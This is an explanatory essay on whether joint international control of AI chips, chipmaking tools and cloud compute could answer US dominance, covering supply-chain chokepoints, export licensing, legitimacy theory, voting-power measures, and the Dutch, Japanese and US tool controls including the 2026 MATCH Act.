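# Joint international control of AI chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing as an answer to US dominance

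## Who controls the supply of AI computing power, and why that control is disputed

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips, wired together by the thousand in data centres. Few companies can design or make these chips, or build the machines that make them, and their governments can decide who else may have them. Steps in a supply chain that depend on so few suppliers are called chokepoints, and the United States has used its chokepoints more than any other state. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 it also announced caps on sales to most of the world, which it has since withdrawn.

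Joint international control would move decisions about the supply of AI computing power from one government to several, or to an international body. Some joint control already exists, such as the aligned Dutch, Japanese and US rules on chipmaking tools, and researchers and officials have proposed much more. They hope that sharing the decisions would spread power and make it easier for others to accept. Whether it could achieve this depends first on who holds which part of the supply.

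### From chip design to the cloud

American firms design nearly all AI chips. Voronoi's chart *Ranked* puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the AI compute that the leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google had roughly 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and China's Huawei about 3%. These shares are measured in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by how many operations it can perform per second relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that real performance can differ from these specifications, so the shares are approximate.

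The scarcest chipmaking tool is the lithography machine that prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies the Dutch firm ASML as the only manufacturer of this machine, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. Older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, come from ASML and from Nikon and Canon in Japan, while American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research sell much of the other equipment. Because these firms are based in different countries, no single government has all of them under its own law.

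Foundries fabricate chips that other firms design. Taiwan's TSMC had 75% of this market in the third quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung 6% and China's SMIC 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026). TrendForce, another research firm, put TSMC's second-quarter share at 72.5% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), within a point of Counterpoint's figure for the same quarter. Both firms count chips of every kind, which probably understates TSMC's share of AI chip production. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the most advanced processes at about 90% as early as 2020.

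AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and supplies it with data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three sellers. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Chinese producers are growing in ordinary memory but have no listed share of high-bandwidth memory, which holds back China's AI chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

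The finished chips go to data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out as cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes for itself.

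American firms dominate chip design and cloud computing, the two ends of the supply chain. Firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control most of the steps in between, and their governments could in principle block supplies independently.

### Why compute can be controlled when data and algorithms cannot

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government might try to restrict any of these. Sastry and colleagues gave the first full explanation of why compute is the one that governments can realistically control, based on four of its properties.

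Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes an industrial site. xAI's Colossus, the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips and $7 billion of hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts its power demand at 300 megawatts, equal to that of 250,000 households. A company needs permits and a grid connection for such a site, and satellites can usually see it.

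Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can deny it to others, for example by unplugging it, and a chip fully occupied by one user's computations cannot run another's. In contrast, anyone can copy published data or algorithms for almost nothing, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

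The remaining properties are that compute is quantifiable and that few firms make it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so a law can set a threshold. Nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. Few firms operate at the critical steps of the supply chain, and new ones take years to enter, so a regulator has few companies to deal with. Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and data and algorithms high on none.

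Sastry and colleagues' argument for governing AI through compute has limits, several of which they acknowledge. Satellite images of a data centre do not show what its owners are computing. Once a developer has trained a model, others can copy it and run a single copy on modest hardware, so control over compute is much stronger before training than after. Chips also reach countries that are meant to be excluded. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Sastry and colleagues also list the concentration of power among the dangers of governing AI through compute, and this danger is at the root of the dispute over American control.

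### Export licences and their reach

Governments exercise this control mostly through export licences. An export licence is the government permission a firm legally needs before it sends a listed item to a given buyer or country. The control list describes items by technical measurements, such as the operations a chip performs per second, so an exporter first checks whether its product exceeds the threshold. If it does, and the destination requires a licence, the exporter applies and names the buyer and the intended use. Officials then approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, handles applications in the United States. The outcome depends heavily on its standard of review. Officials refuse nearly every application under a presumption of denial, but weigh each one under case-by-case review. An exporter with an exemption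 does not need to apply.

The Bureau can quickly change a whole country's access to chips by changing the standard. The January 2025 framework sorted countries into three tiers, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes. Eighteen countries kept unrestricted access through exemptions, China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced an effective ban, and everyone else could buy only under caps and strict checks. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and in January 2026 the Bureau introduced case-by-case review for chips up to that performance. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

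The United States can also restrict who buys AI chips made abroad, because its export rules cover goods that never enter the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, a good from a foreign factory can need a US licence if the good, or essential equipment in the factory, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Practically every advanced foundry depends on American tools, so the rule can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in a third country. Washington extended the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. In October 2022 Washington extended it again, to advanced AI chips for China. A foreign chipmaker that ignores the rule risks losing the American equipment it depends on.

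Proposals for joint control try to answer the complaint that, under this arrangement, one country's executive branch makes decisions for its own reasons that bind the whole world, while those affected have no vote and no appeal. A person harmed by a particular licensing decision can in fact ask a senior official of the same department to reconsider it, but cannot appeal the regulations this way, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau's work from most of the court review that other agencies face. China took the chip controls to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

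A defender of the controls would say that every state may choose what its firms sell, and that an American president answers to American voters. This argument is reasonable when an American firm makes the chip in America, but much weaker when a Taiwanese chip is bound for a third country, whose citizens do not vote in American elections.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can come to hold such a position over foreign firms. Money, information and goods cross borders through networks that businesses built for efficiency rather than statecraft. These networks tend to grow lopsided because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the firms at the centre learn faster than the rest. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs, many of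 them in the United States.

A state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways if its domestic institutions allow it. It can collect information about everyone who passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or it can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it restored penalties, many of which fell on foreign firms, including some with no US presence. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

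Farrell and Newman study two cases in detail. In financial messaging, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, the United States could both monitor others and exclude them, but only as long as its allies agreed. On the internet, it could monitor others without its allies' consent but could not cut a country off, because it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to do so. Even a dominant state's power may therefore depend on its partners or its own law.

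Farrell and Newman mention global supply chains only in passing, as another likely case, and chips fit their account only in part. Licensing does have both effects they describe, since officials learn from an application who is buying and for what, and can cut the buyer off by refusing it. The origins are less alike. ASML became the only maker of EUV machines through expensive engineering that nobody else completed, not because customers were drawn to a popular network.

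Scholars disagree about whether these positions will last. Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected the imbalances to shrink as rivals filled the gaps, while Farrell and Newman expect them to hold in the short to medium term. On chips, recent figures mostly support Farrell and Newman. TSMC's share of the foundry market rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 75% now, and the five big American data-centre owners went from 63% of AI compute to 71% in under two years. SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory is down from 64% a year earlier, but Samsung took most of what it lost, and the combined South Korean share rose from 79% to 83%.

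### What would make control legitimate

People who call American control illegitimate mean more than that they dislike it. An institution is legitimate if it has the standing, and not just the power, to make rules that those subject to them have good reason to accept. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) calls this the right to rule, and separates it from the sociological question of whether people believe the institution has that right. The reason to comply must not depend on what a particular rule requires. A club member has such a reason to follow a rule she thinks silly, because she agreed to follow the club's rules, but a chipmaker has no such reason if it obeys Washington only for fear of losing its tools.

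Buchanan and Keohane argue that simple forms of state consent are a poor test of an international institution's legitimacy. Many states do not represent their own people, and requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. They give more weight to the consent of democratic states and presume an institution illegitimate without it, but they do not think it is sufficient. A weak democracy would suffer too much outside the WTO for its consent to be really voluntary, and democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy is not a workable alternative, because the world lacks both the institutions for it and a public that deliberates together.

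Buchanan and Keohane therefore add three criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustices, which they take to mean at least violations of the least controversial human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people cannot get otherwise. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more, without excessive costs of changing over.
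- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals. Their example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq, in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

They treat these as matters of degree, so an institution's claim grows stronger the more of them it meets. They also expect an institution to release the information critics need and to let critics dispute whom it should answer to, because outsiders often cannot check any of this themselves.

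Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard of legitimacy for multilateral bodies. If we apply it to a national licensing office anyway, the office fails most plainly on consent. Comparative benefit is harder to judge. If American controls do keep dangerous capabilities away from reckless users, the present arrangement keeps some claim to acceptance until somebody offers a workable alternative that does better. Much of the dispute over its legitimacy then depends on whether joint control is feasible. Buchanan and Keohane do give a reason to prefer a joint body, even one that a strong state dominates, because they argue that weak states generally have less to fear from a powerful state inside an institution than from the same state acting outside one.

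The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, where people accept decisions because they had a part in making them, from output legitimacy, where people accept decisions because they solve common problems. American licensing could have some output legitimacy, but it has almost no input legitimacy outside the United States.

Dividing power among more states does not guarantee that the people subject to that power take part in making the rules, or that their interests get due weight. The members of a cartel share control of a market, sometimes on quite equal terms, but their customers still pay the fixed price. The World Bank has many member states, and Buchanan and Keohane grant that it has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries, whose interests it must follow at least where they agree. That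 does not ensure participation or due weight for the people who live under its rules. A committee of chip-supplying states could easily work the same way. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea might gain a real say, depending on their votes and on what the United States could still do alone, but a buyer in Brazil or Kenya would face several governments instead of one and still have no vote.

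## How to tell whether control is shared

A joint body can treat its buyers as a cartel does, and it can also have many members and still leave one of them in charge. Four questions help to detect both problems:

1. Can the other members outvote the strongest one?
2. Can the strongest member act alone anyway?
3. Are the reasons for a refusal public, and the same for every country?
4. Does the refused party get a hearing?

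Voting rules and each supplier's freedom to act alone determine how suppliers share power with each other. Hearings and publicly stated reasons for decisions protect buyers and come close to the openness that Buchanan and Keohane expect of a legitimate institution.

### Votes and vetoes

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. Before 1973, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. Given how many votes each of the other countries had, Luxembourg's vote could never change a result, as the economist Dennis Leech notes in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002).

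The standard measures of voting power are based on swings. If n members each vote yes or no, their votes can combine in 2ⁿ ways. A member has a swing in each combination where a proposal passes with its vote but would fail without it. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, is the member's share of all members' swings, so the scores sum to 100%.

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman divided the same swings by different totals to get two measures of a member's power. The power to prevent action is the member's swings as a share of the outcomes in which a proposal passes. The power to initiate action is its swings as a share of the outcomes in which a proposal fails, which shows how often the member's support would have made a failed proposal pass. Coleman also measured the body's power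 to act, which is the share of all outcomes in which a proposal passes.

In a hypothetical body of four states with 40, 20, 20 and 20 votes, a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Eight of the 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes reach that quota. In seven of them the largest member votes yes with at least one small member. The small members can outvote the largest only if all three agree, which is the eighth. The largest member's vote is decisive in six of the eight, and each small member's is decisive in two. Banzhaf power is a member's share of all these decisive votes, so the largest has 50% and the others have 16.7% each.

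If the quota is raised to 61, the three small members fall one vote short with their combined 60, and so does the largest member with one partner. Only four combinations of votes pass, and all of them include the largest member, which has four of the ten swings.

| | Quota 51 | Quota 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index, largest member | 50% | 40% |
| Banzhaf index, each small member | 16.7% | 20% |
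| Power to prevent, largest member | 0.75 | 1 |
| Power to prevent, each small member | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Power to initiate, largest member | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Power to initiate, each small member | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Power of the body to act | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The higher quota lowers the largest member's Banzhaf index and takes away much of its power to initiate, but gives it an absolute veto. Each small member's power to prevent doubles, because any two of them can now block a proposal that the other two members support, where previously it took all three. The index misses this because it only compares members with each other and leaves out how often the body can act. In *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (2002), Leech uses a fire alarm, which any one person can set off, as the opposite of a unanimity rule. With four members, both rules give everyone a Banzhaf index of 25%, but the power to act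 is 1/16 under unanimity and 15/16 for the alarm.

The same effect occurs on a larger scale at the International Monetary Fund. In 1999 the United States had 17.55% of the votes on its Board of Governors, where the most important decisions require 85%. Leech calculates that moving from a simple majority to 85% cuts the American Banzhaf index from 25% to 3.6%, about the same as Japan's, although Japan had only 6.3% of the votes. Power to prevent rises from 0.76 to 1 for the United States and from 0.17 to 0.998 for Japan. Both countries' power to initiate drops almost to zero, because only about one in 80,000 possible voting outcomes would reach 85%.

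John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, warned in 1943 that a high voting threshold would limit the United States' power to make changes as much as it helped the country block changes it disliked. The Americans wanted the veto anyway because, according to Leech, they did not trust the new institutions. In 1969 the IMF raised the threshold from 80% to 85%, which let the United States reduce its contribution and keep the veto.

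The value of a veto depends on what happens when the body does nothing. If a joint body must approve each export, a member with a veto can block sales to any buyer, but if exports are free until the body adds an item to a control list, a veto lets that member keep trade open. A state that mainly wants to deny chips to others would therefore be content with a veto in the first kind of body but would need to win votes in the second. Capping the strongest member's votes, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did, removes its veto only if the other members have enough votes to pass decisions without it.

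A serious limitation of these measures is that they treat every combination of votes as equally likely. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested that assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. Elections with many thousands of voters differ from a committee of four governments, and Leech defends the calculation as a description of what the rules permit, not a prediction of how anyone will vote. But allies often vote together. If one small member in the hypothetical body always sided with the largest, the pair would have 60 votes. With a quota of 51 they would decide everything and the other two would have no power, while with a quota of 61 they would still need a third member. I would therefore not call the higher quota worse for small states in general, since it protects them from a bloc but also gives the largest member a veto.

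A small member can also gain power by being able to work with opposing sides. In *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, Koki and Leonardos (2018) studied DIMAR, a party with about 6% of the seats. When they counted only coalitions among parties willing to deal with each other, DIMAR's voting power came to 22%, because it could work with parties on both sides of the bailout dispute. A government on good terms with both Washington and its critics might gain in the same way.

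### What a member can still do alone

Voting power matters little if a member can ignore the result. A member's outside option is what it can still do alone when the joint body decides against it.

If a body can ask its members to refuse a sale but cannot oblige them to permit one, it never binds the member that wants the most restrictions. If that member wins a vote, everyone restricts, and if it loses, it can still restrict its own exports. Only the members that would prefer to sell give anything up by joining. To bind the strictest member, the body would need a commitment to permit sales, such as a promise to license every export that the members approve.

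A state's outside option is much stronger if it can also stop sales by foreign firms, as the United States can under the foreign direct product rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Washington used to adopt stricter controls and then give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), now before Congress, would set a deadline. Under a March 2026 draft, officials would have 150 days to persuade allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. The United States would then apply its own controls to exports from any ally that had not complied. It could lift them once the ally adopted equivalent rules, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened those rules.

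The Dutch government can therefore refuse to adopt the controls, but its refusal doesn't exempt ASML from them. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Because the government has no vote on the matter, it has turned to lobbying. In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

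A joint body can still be useful when one member has an outside option. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled bargaining between a superpower and other states that hold vetoes. The superpower's ability to act outside the UN Security Council, alone or with an ally, helps it to reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto. These agreements are usually not the ones it would like best, so the other members still get something. If the others doubt that the superpower would act alone, bargaining can fail even when every state would have preferred a deal. Voeten uses the model to help explain why the Council failed to agree on intervention in Kosovo, where NATO went to war in 1999 without the Council's authorisation.

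America's allies have outside options too. The Netherlands could withhold EUV machines, but this would hurt ASML and its largest customers, so the threat is hard to believe. A comparison of members' outside options should include what each member would lose by using its own.

### Approvals that buyers need together, and suppliers that replace each other

Whether buyers gain or lose from shared control depends on how the suppliers' products fit together.

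Some suppliers provide complementary parts. An Nvidia processor that TSMC fabricates and packages with SK Hynix memory depends on firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and any of the three governments could stop its production. Other suppliers are rivals, and a buyer needs only one of them. A chipmaker can buy etching machines from Lam Research in the United States or Tokyo Electron in Japan.

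Suppose three states each independently approve a buyer with probability 0.8. If the buyer needs all three approvals, it gets access with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If any one approval is enough, it fails only when all three refuse, so its chance rises to 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.99, even though each state is just as strict as before.

A single state controlling the whole supply would have given this buyer a chance of 0.8, so dividing control among three suppliers of complementary parts, each with its own licence, leaves the buyer worse off. The legal scholar Michael Heller describes the general problem in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*. When a resource has too many separate owners, each can block the others' use of it, and if they fail to cooperate nobody can use it. Buchanan and Yoon (2000) modelled this formally in *Symmetric Tragedies* and found that the resource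 goes underused. (This is the economist James Buchanan, not the philosopher who wrote with Keohane.) The problem grows with the number of members. Unanimity is much less likely among the 42 states that coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement than among three.

A joint licence could avoid this. If the three states voted on each buyer by majority and all honoured the result, the buyer's chance of approval would be 0.90, higher than if any one of them had sole control. But each state would have to give up its right to refuse alone, the option a strong state is least willing to surrender.

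Separate licences are sometimes meant to keep access low. Suppose each of three states would mistakenly approve a dangerous buyer one time in five, independently of the others. The chance of a wrong approval is under 1% if all three must approve, and 49% if any one approval is enough. Separate licences are a sensible precaution if most applicants are dangerous, but a heavy burden if most are harmless.

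Aligning rival suppliers has the more consistent effect of taking away the buyer's alternatives. If three rivals agree to follow a common decision as strict as their separate decisions were, the buyer's chance of being supplied falls from 0.99 to 0.8. If they agree to refuse whenever any one of them would, it falls to 0.51. Extraterritorial control can lower the chance to 0.8 without any agreement. If every rival's machine needs American permission, a buyer that Washington refuses gets nothing, whatever the other governments think.

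Supporters of the MATCH Act describe alternative suppliers as a gap to close. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), an advocacy document, objects that China has imported hundreds of DUV machines from the Netherlands while American toolmakers face tighter limits on sales there. The office of Senator Kim, one of the bill's sponsors, argues in a release that foreign suppliers under looser rules undermine the American controls. Both are right about the mechanism, since restricting one supplier achieves little while a rival is willing to sell. The House draft also concentrates on tools for which a listed country such as China has no comparable product in high volume, so a buyer there would have nowhere else to buy them.

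All of these probabilities except the 0.8 for a common decision assume that states decide independently, which is often false. Allied governments share intelligence and have similar fears, so if one refuses a buyer, the others are more likely to refuse it too. If three states always decide alike, the probability of access is 0.8 whether the buyer needs all of them or only one. If no two ever refuse the same request, the probability is 0.4 when the buyer needs all three and 1 when it needs only one. Compared with depending on one such state, needing several approvals never improves the buyer's access, and having several possible sellers never reduces it. Independence is probably a bad approximation for a Chinese military laboratory and a better one for a university in Brazil, which the suppliers have no common reason to refuse.

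### Reasons and hearings

Buyers need some protection that does not depend on how suppliers divide their votes, such as published grounds for refusal that apply to every country.

Outsiders can check whether a rule is the same for everyone only if it is public. When the United States reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking tools in January 2023, some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, and its exact terms were not public. A buyer who was refused a tool at that point could not check whether the refusal followed from the agreement.

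The MATCH Act does better on publicity, because anyone can read its conditions, but they don't apply equally. The House draft names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern, lets the Secretary of State add certain others, and requires a policy of denial for the tools it covers. It exempts existing factories that belong to companies based outside those countries. A South Korean company's existing factory in China could keep receiving machines that a Chinese company could not buy for the same work.

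I think a rule should reflect the different risks that countries pose, but this supports a rule about conduct more than a list of names. If a rule denies tools to any state that does a certain thing, a country denied them can challenge the finding or change its behaviour, and the suppliers could also fall under the rule. The House draft does not specify what would take the five named countries off its list. Officials may have good reason to keep intelligence about a particular buyer secret, but they can still publish the standard they apply.

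A hearing lets the refused party answer, but it is worth little unless that party learns the case against it and someone other than the official who refused can change the decision. American licensing falls short of this standard partly because the exporter applies, so the foreign buyer, who may lose more, is not a party to the application. Any reconsideration also stays inside the Commerce Department, and the House draft would keep the existing exemption from most court review.

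A joint body could offer more than this even if one member held a veto. It could let the buyer reply in front of officials from a state that had not asked for the refusal, and require the refusing state to respond in writing. The refusing state would keep its veto but would have to defend its reasons to someone outside its own government.

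## Dutch, Japanese and US controls on chipmaking tools

The closest thing to joint control of the chip supply today is the alignment of export controls among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make most of the world's advanced chipmaking tools. Each government grants or refuses licences under its own law, without a shared council or votes, but private negotiations have brought their rules close together. In December 2026 the US Congress was about to decide whether to set the Dutch and Japanese governments a deadline for closing the remaining gaps.

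### How the rules came to match

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security published rules meant to stop China from buying or making advanced chips. American firms needed a licence to send tools to Chinese factories that made logic chips of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or newer, or comparably advanced memory chips. The rules also barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting those factories without a licence, even if they worked for a foreign firm. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

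The 2022 US controls on chipmaking tools mostly did not cover ASML's machines. US export law normally applies to a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or if a foreign direct product rule covers it. The US did not write such a rule for tools that year, so Chinese chipmakers could still buy from Dutch and Japanese suppliers until those governments adopted similar controls.

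The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in late January 2023. Japan then added 23 kinds of tool to its control list. Eleven of them deposit thin films, and the rest are for cleaning, heating, lithography, etching and inspection. Japan's licence requirement took effect on 23 July, and the Dutch rule followed on 1 September. ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government declined to renew its licence in 2019 after American pressure. The new Dutch rule added ASML's better immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. It also covered some deposition tools.

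In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which the Dutch rule did not cover. It removed the 25% threshold for sales of these machines to advanced Chinese factories, so any controlled American part brought a machine under US law. The threshold still applied if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government aligned its controls with the American ones by listing both models. This returned the licensing decision to the Netherlands, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington.

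In December 2024 the Bureau used the same method on a larger scale, extending a foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking tools made abroad. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that they would apply equivalent controls themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. In April 2025 the Dutch also began requiring licences for certain measurement and inspection machines. According to ChinaTalk, Washington has not substantively updated its controls on chips and tools since December 2024.

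### What each government licenses

The American rules explicitly target China by listing it as a destination, naming particular companies, and directing officials to refuse nearly every application to supply an advanced Chinese-owned factory.

The Dutch rule describes machines by their technical properties and requires a licence to send one anywhere outside the European Union. It does not mention China. In answers that the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, published in 2024, the government explained that the measures apply to products and not to companies. The fullest account of this principle is in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), an exchange in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, the parliament's record of written questions. Hoogeveen, an MP, asked about the MATCH Act in April, and Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, replied in May that Dutch policy follows the EU regulation on dual-use goods,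 meaning civilian goods with military uses. He said the policy is therefore neutral between countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and an export control is not an export ban.

The Netherlands decides whether to grant an export licence within a legal framework that EU members have agreed, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2022). The security aims are to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, military use and human rights violations. A letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer (2023) sets out the framework for advanced chip technology and adds two aims that are partly economic: avoiding unwanted long-term strategic dependencies and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Preserving leadership can justify refusing a sale that would help a rival catch up, but it can also justify allowing the sale, since the revenue pays for research.

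Japan also avoids naming China, but in a different way. Exporters need individual approval to sell any of the 23 kinds of tool, except to 42 countries and regions that Japan treats as trusted, which do not include China.

Neutral wording fits EU law, gives Beijing less to object to, and lets officials approve a sale to a factory that makes ordinary chips. ASML's exports of immersion machines to China are still only partly restricted, as van Gerven noted in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026). But buyers, whether in China or Brazil, cannot learn from the Dutch text how officials will treat them, whereas a Chinese chipmaker can read in American law that its application will almost certainly fail. Outsiders also cannot check whether Dutch officials treat similar buyers alike.

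ASML's simpler "dry" DUV machines, which print coarser patterns, fall outside the allied rules and need no Dutch licence. Servicing is a larger gap. Lithography and etching machines need regular calibration and new parts, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories. According to ChinaTalk, both firms may still service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, even machines of a type they could no longer sell there, but American toolmakers may not do this. The Dutch government could restrict servicing under its own law, because machine parts can also need export licences. In 2024 an MP asked about letting those licences lapse.

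### The MATCH Act step by step

Four senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. Senate as S. 4281 on 13 April 2026, following a House bill of 2 April. The Senate bill's deadlines would run from the day it becomes law.

Under the bill, the Commerce and State Departments must immediately press every "allied supplier country" to restrict exports. The term covers any country that makes the covered tools and is not a country of concern such as China or Russia. The bill does not list these allies, but Sjoerdsma's answers mention Japan, South Korea, Germany and other European countries as having toolmakers, so the group could be wider than the present three. Each ally would have to deny licences for covered tools throughout the countries of concern, except for existing factories that belong to companies from elsewhere,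 and deny licences to supply or service a separate list of factories.

An ally does not have to copy the American wording, because policies with "the same practical effect" are enough. The Netherlands could therefore keep a rule that names no country and requires case-by-case review, provided its officials refused every covered application from China.

By day 60, the two departments must send Congress a list of covered tools and factories. The public gets a notice that the list has gone to Congress, but the bill does not require officials to publish the list. A tool is covered if no country of concern makes it in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. Sufficient volume means at least 75% of current demand from all countries of concern. If those countries wanted 100 machines of some type a year and Chinese firms could make 60, the tool would be covered whatever its quality. If Chinese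 firms could make 80, officials would also have to ask whether advanced chipmakers elsewhere would accept the Chinese machine as readily as the market leader's. The comparison is tied to the day of enactment, so a tool might stay on the list even if Chinese firms later master it.

Some tools, including every immersion DUV machine, are covered in any case. The factories include those of Huawei, the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, ChangXin Memory and Yangtze Memory, and every Chinese toolmaker. The list also includes their affiliates and firms with which they have a joint research agreement.

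By day 90, officials must brief Congress on the talks, identify the allies that have not adopted the controls, and assess what "positive incentives" might persuade them.

By day 150, the United States must apply the controls to its own toolmakers. For each ally, officials must certify either that it has adopted equivalent controls, or that it has not, that they have exhausted diplomacy without success, and that more delay would materially undermine American national security. They can postpone this certification once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps towards adopting the controls. The Defense and Energy Secretaries must concur, and officials must report what they are doing to prevent stockpiling in the meantime. Stockpiling is a real problem because the law gives Chinese buyers five to eight months' notice.

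If an ally fails to do so, the Commerce Department must take jurisdiction over that ally's tools. The definition of the goods it can reach is very broad, covering any foreign product with more than zero American content, any product made with American technology, and any product containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. The chip clause may matter most. ASML could in theory replace every American part in a machine, although this would be hard because its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the light sources. But it could hardly build a lithography machine without chips, and nearly all foundries use American tools.

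The bill also allows the department to restrict components instead of regulating a machine directly. It could, for example, forbid ASML to use an American light source in any machine bound for a listed factory. According to ChinaTalk, if ASML or Tokyo Electron ignored the rules, Washington could fine them, seize assets or cut them off from American technology. The department may lift the controls once the ally's own controls have the same practical effect.

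### The text in the defence bill

Supporters have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Representative Baumgartner offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The two April bills had differed mostly in tone, but the revised text differs from the Senate's in substance.

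| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Account of diplomacy to Congress | 90 days | 120 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers US control | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay is harmful | Officials do not certify that all allies comply |
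| Licensing policy for exports | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

The longer deadline is a real concession. Japan's 2023 controls took effect just under six months after the allies reached their January understanding, and the Dutch controls a little over seven months after it, so both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. Counted from the American rules of October 2022, however, Japan took 289 days and the Netherlands 329, so only Japan would have met the extended House deadline of 300 days.

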